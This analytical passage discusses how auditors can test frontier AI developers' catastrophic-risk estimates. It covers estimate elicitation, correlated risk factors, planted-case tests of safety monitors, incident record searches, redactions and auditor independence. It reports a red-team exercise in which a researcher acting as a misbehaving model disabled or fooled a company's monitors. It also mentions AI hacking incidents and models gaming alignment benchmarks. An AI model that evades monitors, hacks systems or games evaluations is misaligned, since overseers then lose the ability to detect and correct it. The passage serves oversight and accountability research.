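Auditors who know the developer's answer may drift towards it, so they should write down their own estimates of the two factors before they see the developer's. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did something similar when they recorded their doubts separately before comparing them. Suppose four auditors put the chance of a serious attempt at 15%, 25%, 40% and 60%. Their median, 32.5%, would raise the risk to 0.65%, still within the limit, but the highest estimate would raise it to 1.2%, above the limit. Publishing only the median would hide that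 one of the four auditors thought the model failed.

The auditor can then put the developer's questions to a second group of experts whom the developer did not choose. METR's advice on the Anthropic survey also applies here, namely to use a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an answer option such as "<1%" or the freedom to enter any percentage. If the second group gives very different answers, the developer's figure depends on which experts were asked.

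### When no single factor is wrong

An estimate can be too low even if every factor is right on average. Suppose that one attacker in five is skilled. Skilled attackers get past the safeguards 40% of the time, and those who do cause a catastrophe 60% of the time. For the rest, the figures are 2.5% and 10%. Averaged over all attackers, the chances are still 10% and 20%, as the developer reported. But the chance that an attacker does both is

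0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.025 × 0.1 = 5%

Multiplying the two averages gives only 2%. With a 20% chance of an attempt, that implies an annual risk of 0.4%, but the actual risk is 1% because most attackers who get past the safeguards are skilled. The auditor needs to ask whether the experts who answered 20% were picturing attackers in general or only those who had already got past the safeguards.

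Earlier drafts can show whether an estimate changed after the developer saw the resulting risk. If the first draft put the last factor at 50%, giving a risk of 1%, the auditor should ask what evidence lowered the factor to 20% and when that evidence arrived. The lower figure may still be the better one. METR's reviews show that drafts often change for good reasons, as when Anthropic revised its reports to answer specific objections. The auditor should also look for changes that raised the risk, which would be a sign of honest revision.

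### Planted cases and smaller predictions

Evidence about attempts is only as reliable as the monitoring that records them, and an auditor can test that monitoring directly. For METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to disable the monitors. METR also lists an October 2026 test of OpenAI's monitoring, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found a number of new vulnerabilities in three weeks.

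Attacks like these reveal weaknesses but do not measure how often a monitor fails. To estimate that, an auditor can plant a known number of cases of misbehaviour in ordinary traffic. If the monitors catch 45 out of 50, their true detection rate is probably between 78% and 97%, but only for misbehaviour similar to the planted cases. In 2025 METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors on examples of misbehaviour it had collected. It dropped the idea after talking to Anthropic's researchers, because the examples did not closely match what the monitors were meant to detect.

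With a tested monitor, the auditor can check predictions about events that are much more common than catastrophes. If serious attempts arrive independently and at a steady rate, a 20% chance of at least one in a year implies about one attempt every four and a half years. Suppose the monitors record three in the first year. The chance of three or more would be only about 1 in 600 if the developer were right, so the auditor has strong evidence that its figure is too low. Each attempt has a 10% × 20% = 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. At three attempts a year, the annual risk is

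1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%

That is almost six times the limit, and the auditor found it without a catastrophe having to happen. The check works only if the developer has committed to predictions. In 2025 METR advised Anthropic to make more predictions in advance, and in March 2026 it complained that the company had made too few falsifiable ones about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete.

### Comparing the figure with incidents

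An auditor should also ask for the raw records, because a developer's list of incidents may be incomplete. For example, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts to find the three hacking incidents it disclosed in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. Staff noticed the missed transcripts in August while assembling material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other cases of similar severity.

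The fourth case dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Two months later, METR counted the lack of major incidents in public use as a reason to accept that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. The January case does not contradict this, because it happened during a test. But Anthropic had not yet found it, so METR could not take it into account.

After an incident, the auditor should recheck the input it bears on. For example, if the incident shows that a safeguard was switched off, the developer should change its estimate of how often attackers get past the safeguards, not just the final rating.

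### What an audit cannot confirm

An audit can show that a figure rests on bad inputs, or that it survived serious attempts to prove it wrong. None of these tests can confirm that the annual risk is 0.4%, since even a hundred years without a catastrophe would barely distinguish that figure from 1%, and a figure of one in a million is no easier to verify.

Auditors also lack agreed standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, supports outside evaluation but worries that the science is not yet mature enough to justify talk of "auditing". Companies seldom make standardised claims about risk that someone could clearly verify or refute. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only show that the model learned in training to do well on the benchmark.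 Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same model and disagree without either having made a mistake.

A developer may also withhold the evidence behind an audit from the audit's readers. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the companion to METR's November review, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

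Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. That is a real drawback of publishing the details, but without them a reader can't redo the most important part of the analysis and has to decide how far to trust METR.

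An auditor can at least tell readers how much depends on the missing evidence. METR examined all five passages that Anthropic removed from its March 2026 report and found that none had much influence on the report's conclusions, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a similar statement about redactions. These statements cover only evidence the auditor has seen, and the auditor may not know about documents that the company withheld from it too.

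### Who audits, and on whose terms

Anthropic gave METR broader access in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents outside evaluation as a way for a company to be publicly accountable when it can't publish everything it knows. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted content.

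Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. NDTV reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level while it reviews the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. If a company can block publication, readers may see only the favourable reviews and be misled, even if every published review is honest. When Anthropic still had a veto over METR's reviews in March and May, it allowed METR to say publicly that the reviews were under way, so outsiders could have noticed if one had never appeared.

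Later, in November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A delay could matter as much as a redaction if OpenAI released a model before the findings were published.

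Developers have some legitimate reasons to limit evaluators' access, since anyone who breaks into an evaluator's systems may get its clients' secrets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic could take away. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced the new terms. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably require METR to step aside.

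METR accepts donations but takes no payment for its evaluations. AI companies do give it free access to their models, which it also uses in its research. In November, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, METR published findings that the company had reason to dislike. That is some evidence of independence, but the objection about authority still stands, because METR can criticise a decision to release a model but can't prevent it.

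Even independent auditors can produce a biased result if the developer chooses among them. Suppose five honest auditors would put the same risk at 0.4%, 0.7%, 0.9%, 1.3% and 2%. A developer with a 1% limit could hire any of the first three and pass. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators. A regulator could remove this advantage by assigning auditors at random.

Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, the first American state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A legal duty stops developers from avoiding audits, but what an audit reveals depends on what the auditor must certify. A compliance audit checks whether the developer followed its published framework, and a developer can do that and still get the risk wrong. If a framework promised only a staff survey,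 for example, Anthropic's survey of 16 employees would have satisfied it, even if all 16 had put the chance at 45%. To test the risk estimate itself, the auditor would also need the right to see the inputs, the drafts and the raw incident records.
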